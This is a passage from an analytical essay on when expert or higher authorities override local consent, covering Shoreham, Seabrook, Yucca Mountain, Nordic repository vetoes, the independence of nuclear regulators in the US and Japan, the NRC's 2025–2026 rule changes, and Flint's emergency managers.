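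In May 1988, Governor Mario Cuomo and LILCO announced a tentative agreement to dismantle the Shoreham plant, and they completed the deal in February 1989. LILCO would transfer Shoreham to the state authority for $1 and never run it as a nuclear plant. In return, the state allowed rate increases large enough to restore the company's credit. The NRC granted a full-power licence anyway in April 1989. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, the New York Daily News compared this to a bon voyage party for the Titanic after it hit the iceberg. Richard Kessel, a prominent opponent of the plant, told the Long Island Press that Shoreham would have operated commercially without the deal.

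Shoreham's reactor had run only in tests, at no more than 5 per cent of its capacity, but that was enough to contaminate it. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) puts the plant's construction cost at $5.6 billion, including about $2 billion in financing charges. State regulators blamed $1.4 billion of this on management errors and made shareholders pay it, leaving $4.2 billion for customers. Decommissioning, closure and property costs added $965 million. In 1994 Shoreham accounted for $424 of the average household's electricity bills, or 32 per cent. That summer LILCO's rates were the highest in the country and almost double the national average.

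The county's refusal explains only part of Shoreham's cost. The plant had already cost nearly $4.5 billion by February 1986, about four-fifths of the final figure, and LILCO attributed most of the overrun to changing federal safety requirements. But the company also said that carrying the finished plant cost $45 million to $55 million a month, or more than half a billion dollars for each further year of dispute.

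It is hard to say whether closing Shoreham made anyone safer, and no accident ever tested the evacuation plan. Long Island avoided a small risk of a reactor accident but kept burning oil and gas, which also harm people's health.

### Texas and its waste licence

Texas tried to stop the waste store in Andrews County by banning such storage in 2021, but the NRC licensed it anyway, according to the Federalist Society. The Supreme Court later ruled against the state in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), holding that only the applicant and interveners admitted by the NRC count as parties with a right to sue. A Texas agency had commented on the draft environmental study, warning that the NRC had done too little to stop a temporary store from becoming permanent, but these comments did not make Texas a party.

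Fasken, the company that sued alongside Texas, had asked to intervene. The NRC refused because Fasken had not shown a genuine dispute over a material issue, and an appeals court upheld the refusal. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, objected that the agency's rules for admitting intervenors may be "highly restrictive", according to Axios. His concern is understandable, since the agency initially decides who may later contest its decision. The majority answered that a court can review a refusal to admit someone, but Texas had no refusal to challenge because it had not applied to intervene.

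The ruling left open whether federal law allows private storage away from a reactor, a question on which two appeals courts disagree. It also did not decide whether the Texas ban is valid. After *Pacific Gas*, a ban based on safety would probably fail in court, but Texas can also withhold state permits that the company needs. The federal licence lasts 40 years and is renewable, so the company can wait for a government that supports the project.

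Other private storage projects have failed. *Justices Back Temporary Texas Nuclear Waste Storage Site* (Stohr and Tillman, 2025) said the ruling also strengthened a similar project by the company Holtec in New Mexico, but Holtec abandoned that project later in 2025 because the state opposed it. The NRC licensed another site in 2006, on tribal land in Utah, but the US Interior Department withheld approvals for the lease and the transport route, and nobody built it.

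### Nevada's veto of Yucca Mountain

Congress decided in 1982 that the federal government should bury the country's spent fuel, and in 1987 it named Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site. The 1982 act let a host state veto its selection, but let Congress overturn the veto by a majority in both houses. After experts at the Energy Department studied and recommended the site, Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, vetoed it in April 2002, and Congress had overturned the veto by July. Unlike in the other cases, elected national politicians, rather than experts, overruled the state.

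The project had legal authority, and the department applied to the NRC for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration halted it. In its 2025 opinion, the Supreme Court attributed the slow progress to Nevada's objections and a "not coincidental" lack of money. Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who opposed the repository, led the Senate's Democratic majority from 2007 to 2015. The NRC's staff nevertheless finished their safety review in 2015 and found that the design met most of the requirements, though the government had not secured the necessary land and water rights.

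Federal law still names Yucca Mountain as the permanent site for nuclear waste, but the project remains suspended. The repository's legal limit is 70,000 tonnes, less than the 95,000 already awaiting disposal. Nye County, which contains the mountain, has long been more favourable to the repository than the state of Nevada has. A law requiring consent would have had to specify whose consent counted, the county's or the state's.

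A federal panel appointed after the halt recommended asking for a community's consent before choosing a site. The Energy Department is now inviting states to host campuses for several stages of the nuclear fuel cycle, including spent fuel management, and five states in the South and West advanced in July 2026 (Camacho 2026, *5 states advance in Energy Department's high-stakes nuclear fuel disposal program*). McGinnis, who writes from within the industry, welcomes the competition among states for a role (2026, *Don't Ask States to Become Nuclear Waste Dumps*). But a state may want the jobs that come with a campus and still not want to keep the waste permanently.

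### The municipal veto in Finland and Sweden

Finland's nuclear energy act of 1987 gave the host municipality an absolute veto. The government could approve a repository in principle only if the municipal council agreed and the safety regulator, STUK, found no reason to think it could not be safe. Parliament then had to ratify the decision. The council of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors on the island of Olkiluoto, voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000. Parliament ratified the government's decision in 2001, and excavation began in 2004.

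The experts retained a large role. STUK, the regulator, and its outside specialists had spent more than 250 person-years on the project by the time STUK endorsed an operating licence in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The government made the final decision and granted the licence on 22 October. It is the world's first for a spent fuel repository, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Disposal has not started. Posiva, which built the repository, must first complete its tests and STUK must approve them. EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026) reports that there is no opening date.

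In Sweden, voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected further repository studies in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and the waste company looked elsewhere. It eventually chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, whose council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7 in October 2020. The national government gave permission in January 2022, and construction began in 2025, with disposal expected in the late 2030s. Swedish municipalities have a weaker veto than Finnish ones. The national government may override it for a repository of exceptional national importance if it cannot find another suitable and willing site, though it did not have to do so at Forsmark.

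These two successes do not show that a veto would have saved Yucca Mountain or Shoreham. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had reactors, with the jobs and tax revenue that come with them, and many residents knew people who worked there. The process also selected for willing hosts, since places like Storuman dropped out, and this was the veto's main practical benefit. The Swedish company had done only a preliminary study when a municipality refused, whereas the county at Shoreham refused after LILCO had spent billions of dollars.

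The timing of consent matters because of the commitment problem that Kydland and Prescott described. A locality that can withdraw its consent at any stage cannot credibly promise to accept a plant, and a company that foresees this may never build. Finland addressed this by asking Eurajoki before the digging started and then treating the municipality's decision as settled. The drawback is that people who move to Eurajoki or grow up there must live with a choice that others made in 2000.

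### Seabrook and the power to obstruct

A reactor can open after a legal victory without local consent, although other American cases suggest that such a victory is worthless. The owner of the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire relied on the same realism doctrine as LILCO. Massachusetts begins only a few miles from the plant, and in 1986 its governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to make emergency plans for the towns on his side of the border. The owner went bankrupt in January 1988, but the NRC licensed the plant in March 1990 despite Massachusetts's objections, and it began commercial operation that August.

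Seabrook is still running, and in 2019 the NRC extended its licence to 2050. Massachusetts eventually joined the emergency planning it had boycotted. Under its realism doctrine, the NRC had assumed the state would cooperate only in an accident. The region has only partly accepted the plant. A local group called C-10 challenged the owner's monitoring of cracks in the concrete, and in 2020 an NRC licensing board imposed stricter conditions in response. The dispute had moved from whether the plant should exist to how its owner should maintain it.

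Shoreham and Seabrook both faced determined opposition, but the opponents had different powers:

| Project | Main opponent | What the opponent could still withhold or do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreham | Suffolk County, then New York State | Set the utility's rates and buy the plant | Never ran commercially |
| Seabrook | Massachusetts and nearby towns | Refuse to join emergency planning | In operation since 1990 |
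| Yucca Mountain | Nevada | Use its influence in Congress over funding, and refuse water rights | Suspended |
| Andrews County waste store | Texas | Refuse state permits | Licensed, but blocked by the state |

New Hampshire's own government supported Seabrook, and Massachusetts had no authority over the owner's rates or property in New Hampshire. New York had authority over both LILCO's rates and its property. It is therefore more accurate to say that an override fails when the overruled side still controls something else the project needs. Four cases are too few to establish this as a rule, and the owners' finances also mattered. Seabrook's owner recovered from bankruptcy under a plan that New Hampshire supported, while New York used LILCO's financial weakness to close Shoreham.

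Local and state opinion can also change in a plant's favour. In 2022 California's legislature, which had stopped new reactors in 1976, voted by a large majority to keep the Diablo Canyon plant running past its planned closure in 2025. The state was short of reliable electricity, and the plant had been supplying it for almost forty years. Shoreham never operated commercially, so Suffolk County had no similar experience that might have changed opinion there.

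## Nuclear safety records and the independence of the regulator

In the siting disputes, courts deferred to the NRC because Congress had put it in charge of reactor safety, and they did not have to decide whether it did that job well. A nuclear regulator can fail by giving in to politicians who want cheap power quickly, or by giving in to the companies it supervises, whose engineers usually know the plants better than the regulator's staff do.

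### A promoter that also regulated

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and protecting people from it. The AEC paid for research, subsidized early plants and then decided whether each plant was safe enough to license. The joint committee of Congress that supervised the AEC generally wanted more reactors, so the committee and the AEC's licensees mostly pushed it in the same direction.

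The arrangement lost credibility in a dispute over emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped before it could cool the simulated core. The AEC opened hearings in 1972, and some scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety criteria. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The NRC took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, while research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The act gave the NRC's five commissioners fixed terms and limited the grounds for removing them.

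When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was split in January 1975, the regulators got a new employer, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but their habits changed less. Most of the staff came from the AEC, and they inherited its rules and the plants it had licensed. Two months later, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned for about seven hours and disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor.

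### Three Mile Island and the fall in reactor events

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with a routine failure of the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators. A relief valve then opened and stuck open. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and the two million people nearby received an average dose of roughly 1 millirem, about a tenth of the dose from a chest X-ray. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had made sure that other operators learned from it.

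President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had kept some of the promotional outlook of its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, and that it concentrated on licensing equipment and neglected the people who operated it. This was the first major inquiry into the newly independent regulator, and it recommended reducing the NRC's legal independence by replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could remove. Carter kept the five-member structure but gave the chair more power.

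American plants then became much safer by most measures. The NRC counted 2.38 significant events per reactor in 1985 and 0.10 in 1997. Workers' combined radiation dose fell from almost 800 person-rem per reactor in 1980 to under 100 in recent years. (A rem is 10 millisieverts, and a total in person-rem is the sum of all workers' doses in rem.) The 1974 split cannot explain this pattern by itself, because the worst accident came after it.

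The accident record is much weaker evidence than the count of events. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have run for more than 4,500 since. Excluding small early reactors, Three Mile Island is the only one whose core has melted. Even if the risk had never changed, a single accident would have had about a one in ten chance of falling in the first tenth of the record.

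The industry's own inspections are the main rival explanation for the improvement. Nine months after Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced operators to each plant and grades it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but company chief executives see them, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that this peer pressure worked because every company knew that another accident anywhere could close them all. He also thinks the pressure depended on the NRC. The owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had ignored INPO's criticism for years when the NRC shut the plant in 1987, after finding operators asleep on duty.

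The NRC's reforms and INPO began within months of each other and covered every American plant, so no comparison group can separate their effects. Financial incentives also mattered, because an idle reactor can cost its owner about a million dollars a day. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found no decline in safety at plants that electricity-market reforms had exposed to competition, and some measures improved.

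Davis-Besse had a second near miss in 2002, when workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressure. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to limit the owner's costs. No politician had ordered the delay. The agency had full legal independence when it put the company's finances ahead of its own staff's safety concerns.

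### Japan before 2011

Japan's nuclear regulator was not independent of the government or the industry. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, set up in 2001, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials routinely moved between the agency and the ministry, and the ministry disclosed in 2011 that 68 of its former officials had taken jobs at power companies over a fifty-year period. In 2000 an inspector told the government that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified records of cracks. Officials passed his name to TEPCO, and the public did not learn of the falsification for two years.

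Outside experts sometimes missed the regulator's lack of independence. In 2007, an International Atomic Energy Agency mission judged that NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, was effectively independent of the ministry's energy branch, and suggested only that the law say so more clearly.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant's outside power, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded its backup generators. Three reactor cores melted. TEPCO had designed the plant's defences for a wave of less than 6 metres, although its own engineers had calculated in 2008 that one of 15.7 metres was possible.

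After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed a law creating the first investigation commission in its history and gave it the power to demand documents. Its ten members, led by the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa, interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012. They called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. They found that by 2006 TEPCO and the regulator NISA both knew a large tsunami could cut all power to the plant, but NISA did not make TEPCO act. When a separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered in the early 1990s whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, it asked the utilities to draft the reasons why they need not. The investigators described this as capture, in which the companies' greater technical knowledge had reversed the roles of regulator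 and regulated.

Part of the problem was that NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, had less expertise than the industry. This was exposed only when the Diet, Japan's parliament, used its authority to obtain documents and question officials in public. The Diet did not review the experts' calculations. It had also failed to supervise NISA for a decade, and many of its members had supported the nuclear programme throughout.

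The commission's report suggested that the earthquake might have damaged vital equipment before the tsunami arrived, but later investigations did not support this. The regulator was also not the only factor, because the Onagawa plant faced a wave of similar height under the same agency and shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had chosen to build it almost 15 metres above the sea.

### The new authority

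Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2013 the NRA issued stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, and applied them to existing plants as well as new ones. No reactor in Japan ran between September 2013 and August 2015.

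The NRA has since shown that it will refuse a powerful company. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after finding serious security failures, and it did not lift the ban until the end of 2023. In 2024 it rejected an application to restart the Tsuruga 2 reactor because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the building. Still, it had let 14 reactors restart by the end of that year.

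The independence of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) from politicians is less secure. When the government wanted reactors to run beyond 60 years, the NRA approved a matching change to its rules in February 2023 by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said no new scientific finding justified the change.

| Regulator | Independence from politicians | Independence from industry | Safety record |
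|---|---|---|---|
| AEC (US), to 1974 | Low | Low | Several early accidents, few reactors |
| NRC (US), 1975 to 2024 | High in law | Mixed | One core melt in 1979, then a steep fall in events |
| NISA (Japan), 2001 to 2012 | Low | Low | Three core melts |
| NRA (Japan), since 2012 | High in law, tested in 2023 | Higher | No serious accident, but few reactors running for much of the period |

The two kinds of independence usually rose and fell together, so we cannot tell from the table which one matters more. Fukushima and Davis-Besse suggest that a regulator needs the knowledge and the will to say no to a company, and that legal protection from ministers does not provide either. Closing reactors as a precaution can also do harm. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices after Japan closed its reactors led people to heat their homes less, causing at least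 1,280 extra deaths by 2014.

### The charge that the NRC stifled nuclear power

The NRC's critics extend that argument to the United States. They argue that the public blames a regulator for a meltdown but not for pollution from a coal plant that runs because a reactor wasn't built, so its officials have a reason to be too careful. Kharecha and Hansen, two NASA scientists, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that constant changes to safety rules had quadrupled the real cost of an American reactor, partly by forcing builders to redo finished work. Construction time rose from about seven years in 1971 to twelve in 1980.

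Only two of the reactors the government has authorized for construction since 1978 have entered commercial service, both at Vogtle in Georgia. NuScale says it spent about $500 million and two million hours of work getting its small reactor design through the NRC. The process took six years from application to final certification.

Defenders of the NRC reply that most of these projects had other problems. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island. In a 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering and site supervision, accounted for most of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules caused some of those costs, but poor management and falling productivity on building sites also contributed. The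 NRC licensed the Vogtle reactors within four years of the application. Building them took another eleven years and cost more than $30 billion, and the reactors' designer went bankrupt during construction. The NRC had already approved NuScale's design when the company's first customers withdrew in 2023 because the power had become too expensive.

Recent reviews have also been quicker. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a non-profit that favours nuclear power, reports that the NRC reviewed TerraPower's application for a construction permit in 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. The critics' case is therefore strong for the 1970s and 1980s, when rules changed during construction, but weaker as an explanation of why reactors are so expensive now.

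### Executive Order 14300

President Trump accepted the critics' view. His Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 told the NRC to completely revise its regulations within 18 months. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the order also sets limits of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and 12 months for deciding whether an existing one may keep operating, and commits the government to quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

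Three weeks later, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, without giving a cause. The president's power to remove such officials was also at issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a separate order requires the NRC to submit its rules to the White House, which reviews any it considers significant. Ho Nieh, who became chair in January 2026, told a conference in June that the agency was aligned with the administration on faster licensing but had not compromised safety. He said that "independence does not mean isolation," according to an E&E News article of that title (Acharya, 2026).

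The order moved power from an expert body to the president and restored part of the AEC's double role. It did not override Congress, which had asked for faster licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 but did not write the new rules or vote on them. In its proposed radiation rule, the NRC justifies acting urgently by citing an energy emergency and global competition in artificial intelligence, which are reasons to build reactors but not evidence about the effects of a radiation dose.

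### The radiation rule

US law limits a member of the public to 100 millirem a year from a licensed site, and a worker to 5 rem. Licensees must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the limits but replace ALARA with a graded system, in which a site would have to take more precautions as doses approach the limit (ABC News, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, 2026). Workers could exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within a cap, and the NRC could approve higher public limits in particular cases.

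The NRC argues that nobody can say in advance what "reasonably achievable" requires, so inspectors may demand different things from different plants. It says this can add cost "without a measurable safety benefit" (NRC, 2026). Tucker's test of a clear goal partly supports the agency, because a fixed limit is easier to monitor than a duty to do what is reasonable. But his tests also require the legislature to choose the acceptable risk, and Congress has not done so.

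The proposal fits poorly with the science. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, the disputed assumption that risk is proportional to dose even at low doses. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the proposal still calls this "the most appropriate model" for radiation protection. At the usual estimate of 5 per cent per sievert, a worker who receives the full 5 rem in a year has an added 1 in 400 chance of dying of cancer, and one who receives half that dose has half the added risk. A rule based only on the limit treats both doses as equally acceptable.

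The NRC expects the change to save industry about $9.53 million a year and regulators almost $1 million more, which is small compared with the cost of a single reactor. Under the linear model, an extra 2,000 person-rem a year among workers and the public would cause about one more cancer death for each year of exposure. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a typical figure in US regulation, this would cancel nearly all of the savings. The NRC says it could not quantify every benefit, and Nieh expects designers of new reactors to gain more than existing plants.

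Doses might not rise under the proposed rule. Existing plants could keep their present programmes, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), and work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive anyway. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told the Associated Press that companies would still try to reduce doses. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses, especially from radioactive emissions.

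### What the NRC has finished

In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target to finish rewriting its rules by the deadline of 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September the schedule had slipped. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 15 rules under the order with final dates in 2027, including the security, reactor licensing and radiation rules. The radiation rule is due on 17 February 2027, and the NRC had not issued a final version by early December 2026.

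The rules finished so far mostly concern procedure and evidence. One lets companies support a licence application with test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has already authorized, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. Applicants must still explain how their own design and site differ. Another rule, of 30 October, is meant to complete most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months. Hearings will start as soon as the NRC admits an objection, before its staff have finished their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026). Opponents will have to start arguing their case without the staff's conclusions. Under the Texas ruling, only parties to the proceeding can challenge a licence in court.

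The NRC has also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress created to check the agency's safety judgements. Under a rule announced on 12 November, the committee will concentrate on new designs and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. It may be a sensible use of scarce expertise, but old plants of familiar design can also develop serious safety problems, as Davis-Besse did.

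Some supporters of nuclear power want more procedural safeguards. In the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, Judi Greenwald, president of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, welcomed many of the proposed changes but asked the NRC to publish commissioners' votes and the drafts that staff send them.

Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, asked for much the same on 18 September in 17 questions to Nieh, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. They counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision through 27 rulemakings. They gave the agency 15 days to answer, and asked for any formal dissents by NRC staff and the evidence for allowing workers' doses to be averaged over several years. They also asked what rise in exposure or decline in safety would make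 the NRC restore a requirement it had removed.

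## Flint, Michigan: appointed managers over an elected council

Murray and Kaptur can press the NRC for answers because Congress controls the agency's budget. The city council of Flint, Michigan, had no similar power over the emergency managers who ran the city from December 2011 to April 2015. The governor appointed these managers, one at a time, to repair Flint's finances. While they were in charge, the city began drawing its drinking water from a corrosive river, and one manager refused the council's request to stop.

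### The emergency manager law

Michigan has had a law for taking over insolvent local governments since 1988. Its supporters argue that elected officials put off unpopular tax rises and spending cuts, which a manager who never faces an election can make at once. Economists defend independent central banks in much the same way. A 2011 act greatly expanded the managers' powers, but Michigan's voters repealed it in a referendum in November 2012. Governor Rick Snyder signed a replacement seven weeks later, on 27 December, according to Kannel and Walker's *Michigan Emergency Manager Bill Signed Into Law*. Hughes and Kopec (2022) note in *Michigan's uneven and unequal approach to taking over municipal governments* that the legislature shielded the new act from another referendum by including some spending, because Michigan's constitution does not allow referendums on acts that appropriate money.

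The Michigan Legislature's *Local Financial Stability and Choice Act* (2012) gives a city in a financial emergency four options: an agreement with the state, a manager, an evaluation process or bankruptcy. The state treasurer can reject the city's choice. A manager acts "for and in the place and stead of the governing body", with power over budgets, contracts and staff. A council can remove a manager by a two-thirds vote, but only after 18 months.

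### A pipeline and a river

For about fifty years Flint bought its water from Detroit's utility, which took it from Lake Huron and treated it. The water was safe but expensive. On 25 March 2013 the council voted 7 to 1 to join the Karegnondi Water Authority, a new regional body that was planning its own pipeline to the lake. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the governor's office later cited this vote as proof that local politicians had shared in the decision. But a video of the meeting shows that the council voted to buy 16 million gallons a day from the pipeline and to use the Flint River only if that supply ran short, according to Eclectablog (2016), a blog hostile to emergency managers.

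Until the pipeline was built, Flint could keep buying water from Detroit or treat river water at its own ageing plant, and the manager, Ed Kurtz, chose the river to save money, Fortune (2016) reported. The council's vote had helped create the need for an interim source but did not determine which one. Some elected leaders nevertheless welcomed the river, according to Bridge Michigan's *Flint report offers damning verdict*. According to an account published by the ACLU of Michigan, the pipeline's financing was to blame because officials arranged the bonds in a way that tied Flint to the river until the pipeline was ready.

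Flint switched from Detroit's water to river water on 25 April 2014. Detroit's water had contained phosphate, which forms a protective coating inside pipes. River water was more corrosive and the city added nothing to control this, so the coating broke down and lead got into the water. State regulators had told Flint not to treat the water against corrosion, as Smith (2016) reported for NPR. They wanted two six-month rounds of tests first.

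### The vote of March 2015

On 23 March 2015, after almost a year of complaints about the water's taste, smell and colour, the council voted 7 to 1 to "do all things necessary" to go back to buying water from Detroit. Michigan Public's *Powerless Flint City Council votes to switch water system* (2015) reports that the council's president, Josh Freeman, who cast the only opposing vote, asked what would happen if this meant raising rates by 30 to 40 per cent. Detroit wanted $850,000 a month before Flint had used any water.

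Gerald Ambrose, the manager by then, refused. In a statement published by the City of Flint, he called the vote "incomprehensible", put the cost at more than $12 million a year and said the water met all federal and state standards. But CBS News (2015) reported that the federal government had cited the city for high levels of a disinfectant by-product. The elected mayor, Dayne Walling, also opposed returning to Detroit.

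The vote is weaker evidence of the council's judgement than it looks. Because the members had no power, they did not have to find the $12 million, and they might have hesitated if they had needed to raise the rates themselves. They also did not know about the lead, which most residents first heard about that July.

Ambrose left in April 2015, when the state restored local government, but his refusal remained in effect because the terms of a state loan barred Flint from returning to Detroit's water without the state's approval. The city did not switch back until October, after researchers had found lead in the water and in children's blood. The council voted unanimously to contribute $2 million to the switch, according to Michigan Public's *Flint City Council approves money for switch back to Detroit water* (2015).

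By Ambrose's own figure, staying on the river for those seven months saved about $7 million. Residents later won a civil settlement of $626 million from the state, the city, a hospital and an engineering company. That sum covers all 18 months on the river, not only those after the vote.

### Lead and Legionnaires' disease

American health officials then called for action when a child's blood contained 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre, although no amount is known to be safe. Earlier research reviewed in *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* found that the share of children above that level roughly doubled, from 2.5 to 5 per cent. The average level rose by about 0.5 micrograms per decilitre, from 2.5, which is similar to the ordinary rise in Flint between winter and summer.

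Because of this seasonal pattern, it is better to compare the same months in different years. *Children's Blood Lead Seasonality in Flint, Michigan (USA)* reports that 3.6 per cent of children were above the threshold in the third quarter of 2013, about 7 per cent in the third quarter of 2014 and about 6 per cent in the third quarter of 2015. Between the 2014 and 2015 peaks, the figure fell to 2.3 per cent, the same as before the switch. A prompt return to Detroit water after the March 2015 vote could therefore have spared children most of the second peak, but not the first.

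Some local doctors think the blood tests understate children's exposure. However, *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* reports that the share of young children above the threshold rose after the switch but fell overall, from 5.42 per cent in 2011 to 1.85 per cent in 2019.

The deaths came from Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people catch by breathing in droplets of contaminated water. About 90 people in the area fell ill in two outbreaks, one before the council's vote and one after. The state recorded 12 deaths, but States Newsroom's *Nessel releases final report on Department of Attorney General's Flint Water Crisis* (2026) cites a PBS investigation suggesting the true toll was much higher. It is uncertain how many cases the river caused, since many of the patients had been in the same hospital. In January 2015 the state health department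 asked the county to investigate but dismissed a possible connection with the new water source, according to *When Water Quality Crises Drive Change*. The governor told the public about the outbreaks a year later.

### Financial experts and water experts

Snyder appointed the five-member Flint Water Advisory Task Force in October 2015, and it reported in March 2016 after interviewing 63 people. It held the state's Department of Environmental Quality primarily responsible, because the department had failed to enforce the drinking water rules and then tried to discredit people who raised the alarm. It also criticized the state health department, the governor's office and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had deferred to the state for too long. In its summary, reprinted in Mother Jones' *Task Force* (2016), the panel wrote that the managers "made key decisions that contributed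 to the crisis". Its findings are more credible because it criticized the governor who had chosen its members.

The managers were experts in public finance. "They don't know anything about public health," said Chris Kolb, the Task Force's co-chairman. In Epstein and O'Halloran's model, a legislature gains from delegating only if the official removes enough of the uncertainty. The managers themselves knew no more about water than the council did. Flint is therefore a better test of giving broad power to someone whose knowledge covers only part of the job than of whether specialists should overrule an assembly on their own subject.

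The state had water specialists, but they were also wrong, as Japan's nuclear regulator was before Fukushima. Reporters at Michigan Public concluded that if the department and the city's engineers had done their work properly, it should not have mattered who chose the river. This argument is persuasive about how the contamination began, because an elected council would probably have relied on the same department. But it does not explain the refusal of March 2015. By then most of the council wanted to stop using the river, and they did not need to understand pipe chemistry to decide that.

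### Warnings that nobody had to act on

An elected council is a fairly easy way to find out that something is wrong, because its members drink the same water as their constituents, who know where to find them and can vote them out. Even complaints from people without technical training may be informative, since discoloured water can be a sign of corroding iron, and corrosion also releases lead.

Flint had many such warnings. The warnings below come from three accounts of the crisis: *Getting Serious about Useful Chemistry Learning*, *Vicarious structural racism and infant health disparities in Michigan*, and MIRS News Service's *Flint task force slams EM law, all levels of government* (2016).

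| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | The city's water administrator said the treatment plant was not ready | The city switched anyway |
| From May 2014 | Residents complained about the water | The managers kept using the river |
| October 2014 | General Motors said the water was corroding car parts | The company's plant went back to Lake Huron water, but residents did not |
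| October 2014 | Members of the governor's staff suggested returning to Detroit | The state left the managers' decision in place |
| March 2015 | The council voted to return to Detroit | Ambrose refused |

Most of these warnings reached people who had the power to change course but were not accountable to Flint's voters. Ken Sikkema, the Task Force's other co-chairman, told MLive (2016) that Snyder "was relying on only one expert", the environment department, and not on outside scientists, the county health department or residents. When an assembly loses its powers, the remaining officials may have only one source of information and no quick way to learn that it is wrong.

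Elections are only a partial remedy, since Mayor Walling heard the same complaints and still supported using the river for the city's water. Voters replaced him in November 2015 but had no way to remove Ambrose.

Newark, New Jersey, had high lead levels in its water a few years later under an elected mayor and council, so this kind of failure can happen without an emergency manager. Researchers also study Flint because its water became dangerous, not because it is typical of cities under state control. The dated votes and emails make it possible to trace how an override prolonged the harm there, but finding out how often that happens requires a comparison with other cities.

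### Other cities under managers

Detroit is the usual counterexample. Its manager, Kevyn Orr, took the city through bankruptcy quickly. A commentary by Michigan Public (2016) suggests that this worked because Orr created some checks on himself and acted under intense public scrutiny. A federal judge also had to approve his bankruptcy plan, whereas in Flint, Ambrose could reject the council's request by himself.

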